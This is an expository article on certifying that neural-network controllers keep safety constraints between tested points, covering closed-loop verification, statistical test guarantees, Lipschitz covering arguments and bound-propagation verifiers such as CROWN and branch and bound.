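# Certifying that a learned controller keeps its constraints between tested points

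## Learned controllers, constraints and the gaps that testing leaves

A learned controller is a neural network, trained from data or by trial and error, that turns a measured state or a camera image into a control command, such as an acceleration for a car or a turn rate for an aircraft. Engineers usually test such a network by running it, in simulation or on a real vehicle, from many starting situations and looking for failures. Because the possible situations form a continuum, no finite number of runs can cover them all. Formal verification tries to cover the untested situations too, by proving a statement about every situation in a stated set. A successful proof yields a certificate, which is a mathematical result about a stated model and input set and is separate from a regulator's approval.

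### The closed loop and the claim about it

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and represent it by differential equations, x' = f(x, u), where x is the state (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds), x' is its rate of change and u is the command. The network N computes the command from the state, u = N(x). The plant and controller together form a closed loop, in which the command changes the state and the new state determines the next command.

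Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report the results of a yearly friendly competition among tools that prove properties of such loops. One of its problems is a cruise control whose state holds the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, one behind the other. A network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed, and outputs an acceleration command c. The rear car's acceleration a follows a' = −2a + 2c, minus a small term for air drag, so it approaches the commanded value with a time constant of half a second.

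The network runs on a computer that reads the state at fixed instants, and each command stays constant until the next reading. This arrangement is called sample-and-hold, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives its other common name, zero-order hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the form u(t) = N(x(iδ)) for all t from iδ to (i+1)δ, where δ is the control period. The cruise control has a period of 0.1 seconds, so at 30 metres per second the car travels three metres on each command.

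Leaving the hold out of the model can change the result. In another problem from the competition, the angle of an inverted pendulum must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second into the run. Three tools proved that it does when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only model the controller as acting continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run of that version in which the angle doesn't reach the permitted range in time.

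A constraint is a condition that the system must keep, written g(x) ≤ 0. The rear car has to stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' worth of its own speed v behind the car ahead, so with d for the distance between them, g(x) = 10 + 1.4v − d. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and brakes; the rear car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. At the outset the constraint therefore holds with more than 26 metres to spare, and the open matter is whether it still holds at every moment of the next five seconds. Written out, the claim is:

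for every starting state x(0) in the set X₀, and for every time t from 0 to T, g(x(t)) ≤ 0.

All four tools proved it for the cruise control, the slowest in 3.2 seconds, though immrax again did so without the hold. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole literature on verifying robot controllers as attempts to prove claims that begin "for all initial states". No number of good runs can prove such a claim, because a single violation from one untested starting state would disprove it.

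### What lies between tested points

A tested point is one starting state, condition or instant at which somebody simulated, drove or checked the system. For example, an engineer may test the cruise control with the car ahead at 80, 85 and 90 metres, and a driver may later switch it on at 83.7 metres. A finer grid narrows such gaps but needs many more runs. The problem above has four uncertain starting quantities, so testing ten values of each takes 10,000 runs, and neighbouring positions of the car ahead are still more than two metres apart. The competition's quadrotor has six, so ten values of each would require a million runs. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, point out that even extensive random sampling leaves the inputs between samples unassessed, and they reject it as a means of verifying safety.

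How much can hide there became clear from work on ACAS Xu, a system that gives turn advice to unmanned aircraft so that they avoid others. An early prototype replaced a huge lookup table with 45 small networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They then worked backwards from near-collisions, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and found starting states from which the networks steer into one. For comparison they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft lose their vertical separation over time. The average was 0.07 unsafe runs per batch, or seven in 150 million, so at least 93 of the batches found nothing at all. No failure in those simulations had the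 aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second; the backward search found one at 964. (What a clean batch does support, as a matter of statistics, is a separate question.)

Testing also leaves gaps between driving conditions. A car that passed its tests in light and moderate fog may later meet fog of a density in between. Researchers tend to study fog at a few fixed densities. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, use five levels from clear to very heavy and train a separate perception network for each. At the heaviest level this raised recall, the share of the objects present that the network finds, from 7.6% to 23.2%. *FogDrive* (2026) renders the same driving scenes at several calibrated densities and reports that training on several works better than training on one, which suggests that competence at one density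 does not simply carry over to the next. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for generating driving tests, instead treats fog density as a continuous number from 0 to 1 and samples it together with the starting gap and the speed of the car ahead. Of these continuous quantities, fog density appeared to matter most for failures. Sampling still leaves the densities between samples untested.

In principle, a condition can often be treated as part of the state. One adds a component p with p' = 0, which can start anywhere in a range and then stays constant, so the gap between conditions becomes a gap between starting states. JuliaReach, one of the competition's tools, handled a disturbance in a simple car model this way. The method requires an equation for how p enters the system. Such an equation is hard to obtain for fog in a camera image, which is a serious problem for driving controllers.

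The remaining gap is the time between samples. If a test log records a car's position in its lane once a second, a wheel can cross the line 0.3 seconds after one entry and return 0.3 seconds before the next without the log recording it. Formal proofs can have the same gap. Bak and Tran checked for collisions once a second, but two of their aircraft flying head-on at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second each would cross the full 1,000-foot width of the forbidden zone in about 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) likewise replaces the differential equation with steps, where each new state is the old one plus its rate of change times δ, and requires the system to avoid unsafe states at each step. Such a proof covers all starting states in its set but does not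 establish what the continuous vehicle does between steps.

### Why good results on both sides are not enough

People interpolate between tests all the time, often rightly. A shelf that carries 10 kilograms and 20 kilograms will carry 15, because more load never makes a shelf sag less. That inference rests on knowledge about shelves, and nobody has the corresponding knowledge about a trained network. (Even a parabola can pass at both ends of an interval and fail in the middle.)

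The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network fail even though a person would hardly notice how they differ from inputs it handles correctly. Researchers first found them in image classifiers. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) applied the idea to driving, using generated fog designed to mislead networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image.

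This matters even without an attacker. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the number that encodes its angle jumps from −π to π. The physical situation barely changes, but the network receives a very different input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Safe interpolation would require a limit on how fast the output of the whole loop can change everywhere between the tested points, and that limit would itself have to be proved.

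### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a claim and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the claim holds for every starting state in the set. "Refuted" means the program has found a counterexample, a starting state from which the constraint fails. "Unknown" means it has done neither, or has run out of time.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two standard qualities of a verifier. It is sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true claim as true. Neither is enough on its own, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Szász and colleagues also observe that a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound. People do much the same when they read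 a clean test campaign as a proof.

Safety work requires soundness, and the scoring at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. However, soundness is always relative to the model. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic can fail for the same network on real hardware.

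Most sound methods compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every value a quantity can take, though it may also contain values the quantity never takes. If the whole enclosure satisfies the constraint, so does the system. If part of it does not, the system may violate the constraint, or that part may contain only values the quantity never takes. *FAME* (2026) describes the second case as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The verifier cannot distinguish the two cases from the enclosure alone, so an "unknown" result does not indicate whether the system is safe.

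In the results that Sasaki and colleagues collected, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that has to climb to a given height and stay there. CORA proved the same claim in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. On a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach found proofs. For a spacecraft docking problem, both tools that reported a result returned "unknown", so whether the claim is true remains open, although simulations look fine.

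Cutting a set into pieces tightens the bounds on each piece, and Akinwande and colleagues explain that doing this systematically can restore completeness for a network on its own. No such remedy exists in general for a closed loop without a time limit. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) constructed a network with six hidden layers and three inputs and outputs that performs one step of a simple computer with two counters. The plant copies the command into the state, so repeating the loop runs the program. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain state therefore amounts to deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in every case. For a network that runs only once, with linear limits on its inputs and outputs, the same kind of question is NP-complete, so it can be solved, but no known method stays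 fast in the worst case.

### Commands within limits, vehicle out of its lane

A claim about the network alone, such as "for every input in this set the output stays in that range", is an open-loop claim. A closed-loop claim is about the states that the plant and network produce together over time.

A small calculation shows how much they can differ. Let a car travel at 30 metres per second, let y be its offset from the lane centre in metres and ψ its heading relative to the lane in radians, both small. Then y' = 30ψ and ψ' = u, where u is the commanded turn rate. Suppose the network has learned u = −0.02y. For every offset up to 2.5 metres, the command stays within a limit of 0.05 radians per second and turns the car towards the centre, so both open-loop claims are true.

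Suppose the car starts in the middle of the lane with its nose pointing 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to one side. Ignoring the hold, the two equations combine into y'' = −0.6y, which gives y = 1.94 sin(0.77t) from this start. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side. It crosses the line after about 0.6 seconds and drifts nearly two metres off centre, even though no command exceeds the limit or steers in the wrong direction. The car could have stayed in its lane within that limit, because turning back at the full 0.05 radians per second from the start would have stopped the drift at 0.75 metres. The network responds to offset but not to heading, and no check of its outputs against the limit would have exposed this.

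*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-dosing controller, makes the general point that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the controlled system stays safe over time. The same underlying software can, however, be used to analyze both the network alone and the controlled system. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026 to the composite function that maps each state to the next, which includes both the plant and the network.

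Much of the research on verifying the ACAS Xu networks concerned open-loop properties, for instance that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. When Bak and Tran included the aircraft's motion in the analysis, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one such collision, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path.

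## What finitely many tests can establish

Suppose an engineer draws n starting states at random, simulates the closed loop from each and sees no violation. If a fraction p of all draws leads to a violation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, since e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For example, 10,000 runs without a violation give a limit of 0.0003. This is called the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

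An upper limit on the violation rate does not rule out violations. Suppose the region of states that lead to a violation fills one millionth of the tested set. If the test states are drawn uniformly at random, 10,000 runs all miss that region with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 = 0.990. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a violation, and even then the region may exist. A fleet making a million trips a day from states drawn the same way would start in it about once a day.

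In Bak and Tran's aircraft simulations, a batch of 1.5 million encounters with no failures supports an upper limit of two failures per million encounters. The failure rate over all batches was about one in 21 million, so the limit was correct. The collisions that their backward search found do not contradict this limit, because it applies only to encounters sampled the same way as in the simulations.

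### Scenario and conformal guarantees

The rule of three covers a finished controller and a batch without failures. If k of N independent runs fail, the binomial distribution gives a more general limit: the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of N. With k = 0 and β = 0.05 this is the rule of three again.

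Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied the formula to a network trained to identify the starting states from which three cars can avoid each other. They simulated 3,684,118 states from the supposedly safe set, and 731 led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is therefore safe. The state has nine components, so a grid with 50 values of each would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ points, but the formula does not depend on the number of components, which makes statistical guarantees attractive.

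Scenario optimization covers the case where an engineer also uses the samples to choose the design. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the standard result for convex problems, which are roughly those without misleading local optima. If the engineer tunes d parameters so that the constraint holds in all but r of m sampled scenarios, the probability that a fresh scenario violates it is on average at most (r + d)/(m + 1). Tuning five parameters on 9,999 scenarios and allowing violations in ten gives a bound of 15/10,000, or 0.15%. Training a network is a nonconvex problem with thousands of weights, so the formula is of little use there. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by testing the finished network on fresh samples.

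Conformal prediction replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a score. For the cruise control, the score could be the largest value that g reaches during a run. If an engineer records the scores of 999 runs, the next run's score exceeds the tenth-largest with a probability of at most 10/1,000. If the tenth-largest score is −2, the next run keeps at least two metres to spare with at least 99% probability. Conformal prediction and scenario optimization largely share the same mathematics. Lin and Bansal proved that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, and O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, worked out the connection in both directions.

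Both families assume that the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but ten thousand consecutive frames from a single drive are not, and Calafiore leaves such dependent series out of scope. The basic guarantee is an average over all runs. If 1% of runs take place in fog, a controller that fails in every one of them can still meet a 99% guarantee.

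When the conditions of use differ from those of the tests, someone has to bound the difference. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explicitly assumes that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε. If that distance is measured by total variation, a common choice, the failure rate can rise by as much as ε. A shift of 0.01 would raise the limit of 0.0003 from 10,000 runs to 0.0103, so nearly all of the new limit would come from the shift.

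### Billions of test kilometres

By the same arithmetic, tests on real roads must cover very long distances. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) repeats the well-known example of a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. The example comes from a 2016 book chapter on releasing autonomous vehicles for production, which used German accident statistics.

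The chapter treats fatal accidents as independent random events. By the rule of three, a vehicle no safer than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of covering three times their average distance between fatal accidents without having one. About two billion motorway kilometres without a fatal accident would therefore be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. But a vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only one time in 20, and a vehicle would have to be about 4.3 times safer to have an even chance of passing.

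The figure of 6.62 billion kilometres is based on a more lenient requirement, that a vehicle about twice as good as human drivers should have an even chance of passing. Over that distance, it would have five fatal accidents on average. Ghalan and colleagues mention the 5% error level but neither the factor of two nor the even chance, so the figure looks like a fixed distance for proving any improvement, when it could be higher or lower under other assumptions. Strictly speaking, a changed version of the software would also have to start again from zero. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) considered the comparison with human drivers unsettled for vehicles already in service.

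### From samples to a proof

Excluding failures between tested points requires knowledge about the system in addition to the samples. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) classify guarantees derived from data by what justifies them. Some are statistical. Some use structural knowledge such as monotonicity, which makes the inference about the loaded shelf safe. Others use Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change.

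A function g has the Lipschitz constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose that every state in the set lies within η of a tested state, and that every test passed with margin Lη, so that g ≤ −Lη there. Then g ≤ 0 on the whole set. To see this, take any state x and a tested state z within η of it:

g(x) ≤ g(z) + L‖x − z‖

≤ −Lη + Lη = 0.

The guarantee is deterministic and holds however the engineer chose the tested states, as long as the gaps between them are no wider than η allows.

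The price is the number of tests. Take L = 10 and a margin of 0.1, so η = 0.01, on a box with sides of length 1. If distance means the largest difference in any single component, each tested value covers an interval of width 0.02, and 50 values per dimension are enough. This makes 50⁴ = 6.25 million points in four dimensions and 50¹², about 2.4 × 10²⁰, in 12. At a million simulations a second, the second grid would take almost eight million years. (With ordinary straight-line distance, a square grid in four dimensions already needs 100 million points.)

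Random sampling covers the box less efficiently. One way to leave no hole in four dimensions is to divide the box into 100 million cells of width 0.01 and draw enough samples that every cell contains at least one. About 2.1 billion draws achieve this with 95% confidence, so the result is again statistical. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines N random samples in d dimensions with a Lipschitz constant and obtains an error proportional to N^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples in four dimensions and 16,384 times as many in 12.

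In a closed loop, the worst value of g over the whole run has to stay below zero. The Lipschitz constant of this worst value, as a function of the starting state, depends on how far neighbouring runs drift apart. If the rate of change x' varies by at most K per unit of distance, two runs that start a distance r apart are at most r·e^(Kt) apart after time t. For the car that drifted out of its lane, K is 30 in metres and radians, so the factor e^(Kt) is about 10¹³ after one second, but a radian of initial heading never produces more than 39 metres of offset. Rescaling the heading lowers K to 0.77 and the one-second factor to 2.2. After ten seconds the factor is still about 2,300, although in these units neighbouring runs of this car do not drift apart at all.

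### Finding a valid Lipschitz constant

The proof depends on L, which for a learned controller has to account for the network. Most such networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies the ReLU. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and the matrix increases it by at most a factor called the matrix's norm, which is easy to compute. Multiplying the norms of all layers therefore gives a valid L for the network.

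This bound is often far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, two ReLU neurons compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Ten copies of this network stacked in sequence still compute |x|, but the product grows to 1,024. The covering argument then requires 1,024 times as many points per dimension as the true constant would.

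Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, can give a tighter bound by accounting for how layers interact, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. Another way to tighten the bound is to compute a separate constant for each small cell of inputs, using bound propagation to find which neurons can switch on or off there.

The exact constant is hard to compute because of this switching. While no neuron switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its steepness is easy to compute. The true L is the largest steepness over all on-off patterns that occur somewhere in the input set. A network with five layers of 20 neurons each, like the one in the cruise control, has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 10³⁰. Far fewer can occur with five inputs, but finding the steepest still requires a search. The problem is NP-hard even for networks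 with a single hidden layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

Estimating L from data as the steepest slope between any two tested points can give a value that is too low but never one that is too high, because every such slope is at most L. For example, a network with three ReLU neurons can equal −0.1 everywhere except between 0.495 and 0.505, where it spikes to +0.1 at 0.5. On a grid with adjacent points at 0.49 and 0.51, every measured value is −0.1, so the estimated L is zero. The true L is 40, and the constraint fails at 0.5.

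An error bound that depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant is itself an estimate. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) bounds the error of a network that imitates a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. The bound holds for a given state if a training point lies close enough and in the same region of the problem. Extending the bound to all regions requires an upper limit on their Lipschitz constants, which the paper leaves to be estimated. If that estimate is too low, the extended bound can be wrong.

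Sometimes no finite L exists. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves a covering result for environment models checked against recorded transitions, but notes that the result does not apply to a wall, because motion changes abruptly on contact. The jump from −π to π in the angle input of the ACAS Xu networks poses the same problem. One would have to cut the set along the jump and cover each side separately.

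### The covering argument in use

Since the number of points is the main obstacle, recent work tries to place them where they matter. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) check a candidate barrier certificate h, a function that is at most zero in the region the system must never leave. They want to prove that a step from anywhere in this region ends inside it. The tests have little room for error near the edge, where h is close to zero, but deep inside the region the next state could be far from the tested one and still be safe.

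In the simplest version of their result, every tested state x passes with h(next state) ≤ (1 − α)h(x) − δ, for a chosen α between 0 and 1 and a margin δ. In a layer where h is at most −c, the tests may then lie as far apart as

ε = (δ + (1 − α)c) / (L_h L_f),

where ε is the largest permitted distance from any state to a tested one, and L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of one step of the closed loop. With L_h = 1, L_f = 2, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, this distance is 0.01 at the edge and 0.1 where h is at most −0.2. In four dimensions the inner layer therefore needs only one ten-thousandth as many points for the same volume.

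*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the region small instead. Its method starts from a system that already has a barrier certificate and constructs a new piece of certificate around an obstacle that appears later. It imposes the conditions for the new piece only at grid points, with margins that follow from the grid spacing and the Lipschitz constants, which proves that the conditions hold at every state in the region. The method succeeded for all five new obstacles in each of four benchmark systems, including a pendulum and a car that has to rock itself up a hill. After the first obstacle, most repairs took 11 to 85 seconds on average, depending on the system. Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch did not finish within two hours in most cases.

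The hill-climbing car's state has only two components, position and speed, which keeps the grid manageable. Even so, the result depended on the width of the strip around the obstacle. The quickest form of repair succeeded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the default width and failed at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.4 times. Neither this method nor that of Mulagaleti and Del Prete covers the motion between time steps.

The argument fails for power grids. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) examines a grid model with 39 nodes, whose states and time together form a 78-dimensional set, and a larger one with 118 nodes. On the larger model, a prototype could certify only cells with a radius of about 9 × 10⁻¹² degrees, even under optimistic assumptions about the constants. Covering one degree of a single angle would take some 56 billion of these cells. On the smaller model, the quantity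 being checked had the right sign at every sampled state, but the paper explicitly describes this as a screen of a finite set, not an enclosure. It concludes that finer cells will not help and that a proof would need a sharper argument, such as one that uses monotonicity.

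## Bounding a network's output over a whole set of inputs

Bound propagation passes a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, instead of testing individual points. It produces an interval that contains every possible output for that set. On their own, these bounds can settle only open-loop claims, but most closed-loop methods use them as a component.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

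Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of numbers. If a lies in [1, 2] and b in [3, 5], then a + b lies in [4, 7] and a − b in [−4, −1]. The same method bounds the weighted sum inside a neuron. For the lower bound, each positive weight multiplies the lower end of its input's range, and each negative weight multiplies the upper end. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its true output range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output separately by [0, 1] and adds the bounds, which puts y in [0, 2]. This bound is sound but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5, so a verifier using it would return "unknown" although the claim is true.

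For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, which requires x = 1 and x = −1 at once. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. This is called the dependency problem, and it occurs even in x − x, which is always zero but gets the interval [−2, 2].

Depth can make it much worse. Suppose one layer turns a pair (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), and the next layer does the same. Together they produce (2p, 2q), so inputs in [−1, 1] give outputs in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic arrives at [−4, 4]. After ten such pairs of layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. (A ReLU network can contain these layers: adding a large constant before each ReLU and subtracting it afterwards keeps every neuron switched on.)

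Splitting the input domain tightens the bound. On [0, 1], the second neuron of the small network is always zero, so y lies in [0, 1]. The same bound holds on [−1, 0], where the first neuron is always zero. Together, the two halves give the true range, [0, 1]. The cut doesn't have to be at zero, since three equal pieces give the same range.

### A line above and a line below

Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the input. Its best-known form is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) to certify image classifiers. CROWN replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one bounding its output from above and the other from below.

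Suppose the input p of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and if l ≥ 0, it always equals p, so no approximation is necessary. If l < 0 < u, the neuron can switch on or off within the set. Such a neuron is unstable, and its output obeys

αp ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u].

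In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the upper line is (p + 1)/2. The first neuron's input is x and the second's is −x. Substituting these gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

With the same α for both neurons, the lower lines add up to αx − αx = 0. The x terms cancel, which couldn't happen if we kept only each neuron's range. Linear bounds therefore find the true range [0, 1] without any splitting.

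In a deeper network the substitution runs backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
3. Replace the input of each of these neurons by its formula in terms of the previous layer.
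4. Repeat until only the network's inputs x₁, x₂, … remain, in an expression such as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b.
5. To get a number for the upper bound, set each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end if it is negative.

The lines in step 2 require l and u for every neuron. CROWN computes them with the same procedure, starting with the first layer and treating each neuron in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the amount of computation grows at most in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report computing bounds for networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

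The choice of α, the slope of the lower line, can greatly affect the bound. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For example, let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, with x in [−1, 1]. The upper bound on y is (x + 1)/2 + αx. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 2, while α = 0 gives the true maximum of 1. Plain intervals also give 1, so linear bounds with a fixed rule for the slopes can be looser than intervals.

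α-CROWN removes the fixed rule. It treats every slope as adjustable and improves the final bound by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step search that also trains networks. Because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, the bound is sound even if the search stops early.

The same scheme works for any function that fits between two lines. For the S-shaped tanh, these lines are tangents and chords. Li and colleagues also list rules for sines and products, so their verifier can handle a plant's equations along with the network. For a product xy with x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, the lower bound follows from (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂. Where a straight line fits a curve badly, a polynomial can follow it more closely but takes more computation.

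### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

Even the best lines can leave a gap between the computed bound and the true maximum. Let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of y is 2. Each neuron's input p lies in [−2, 2], so its upper line is (p + 2)/2. The two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3. Changing α doesn't affect this bound, because it doesn't use the lower lines.

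The gap arises because a convex region around the graph of an unstable ReLU includes outputs the ReLU cannot produce. The smallest such region is a triangle whose sides are the upper line and the two branches of the ReLU. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle permits 1.5 for each. Any method that uses only the triangles therefore has to allow 3 as a possible output.

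Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much verifiers lose this way. They showed that many fast verifiers approximate one linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints that contains all the triangles. They then solved that program exactly for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions barely narrowed the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so better slopes alone would not have helped those verifiers much.

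*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit while still treating one neuron at a time. It uses the range of each separate input to the neuron, whereas the triangle uses only the range of their weighted sum. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ hold for all permitted inputs, and their right-hand sides add up to exactly 2. This approach is also limited, because finding the tightest convex relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying the network exactly.

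### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. It first computes a bound for the whole set. If that bound is too loose to settle the claim, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

Splitting the inputs means cutting the input box into pieces. In the last example, one cut at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound from 3 to 2.67. The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. Li and colleagues often prefer to cut the input whose edge length times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, because that input affects the bound most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

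Splitting the input set into pieces works well for controllers with few inputs. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into 16 parts gives about a million pieces. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and if the range of each were halved, the number of pieces would have 925 digits.

For such networks, verifiers split on neuron states instead. They consider two cases for an unstable neuron, on (p ≥ 0) and off (p ≤ 0), and the neuron is exactly linear in each. The example has two unstable neurons, so there are four cases, with outputs 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the bound is now exact. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases, although a good verifier settles most of them in large groups.

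Ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of such a split. For example, when the neuron ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] is on, its output is x. Ordinary propagation gives a lower bound of −1, the smallest value of x on the whole box, even though x can't be negative in this case. β-CROWN builds the condition x ≥ 0 into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0, as Akinwande and colleagues explain. Here it subtracts βx from the output. This never raises the value where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx over the box is a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1, the expression is zero everywhere, and the bound rises from −1 to 0. Any β ≥ 0 is sound, so the verifier can tune these multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes α.

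The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It typically first searches briefly for counterexamples, then computes bounds once over the whole set, and starts splitting only if neither step settles the claim.

### Exact solvers and NP-completeness

Exact solvers encode the network itself instead of an approximation. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver treats each ReLU as a logical choice: either its input p ≤ 0 and its output is 0, or p ≥ 0 and its output is p. The solver tries combinations of choices, checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold, and backtracks if they can't.

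Mixed-integer linear programming expresses the same choice with a variable z that is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with input p and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ uz and h ≤ p − l(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces h = p, and setting z = 0 forces h = 0. If z may also take fractional values, the constraints describe exactly the triangle from before. The solver starts from that relaxation and branches on the values of z, so it also performs branch and bound. It typically solves a linear program for each case, which gives tighter bounds than CROWN's closed formulas but takes far longer and makes poor use of graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that these encodings do not scale to large networks.

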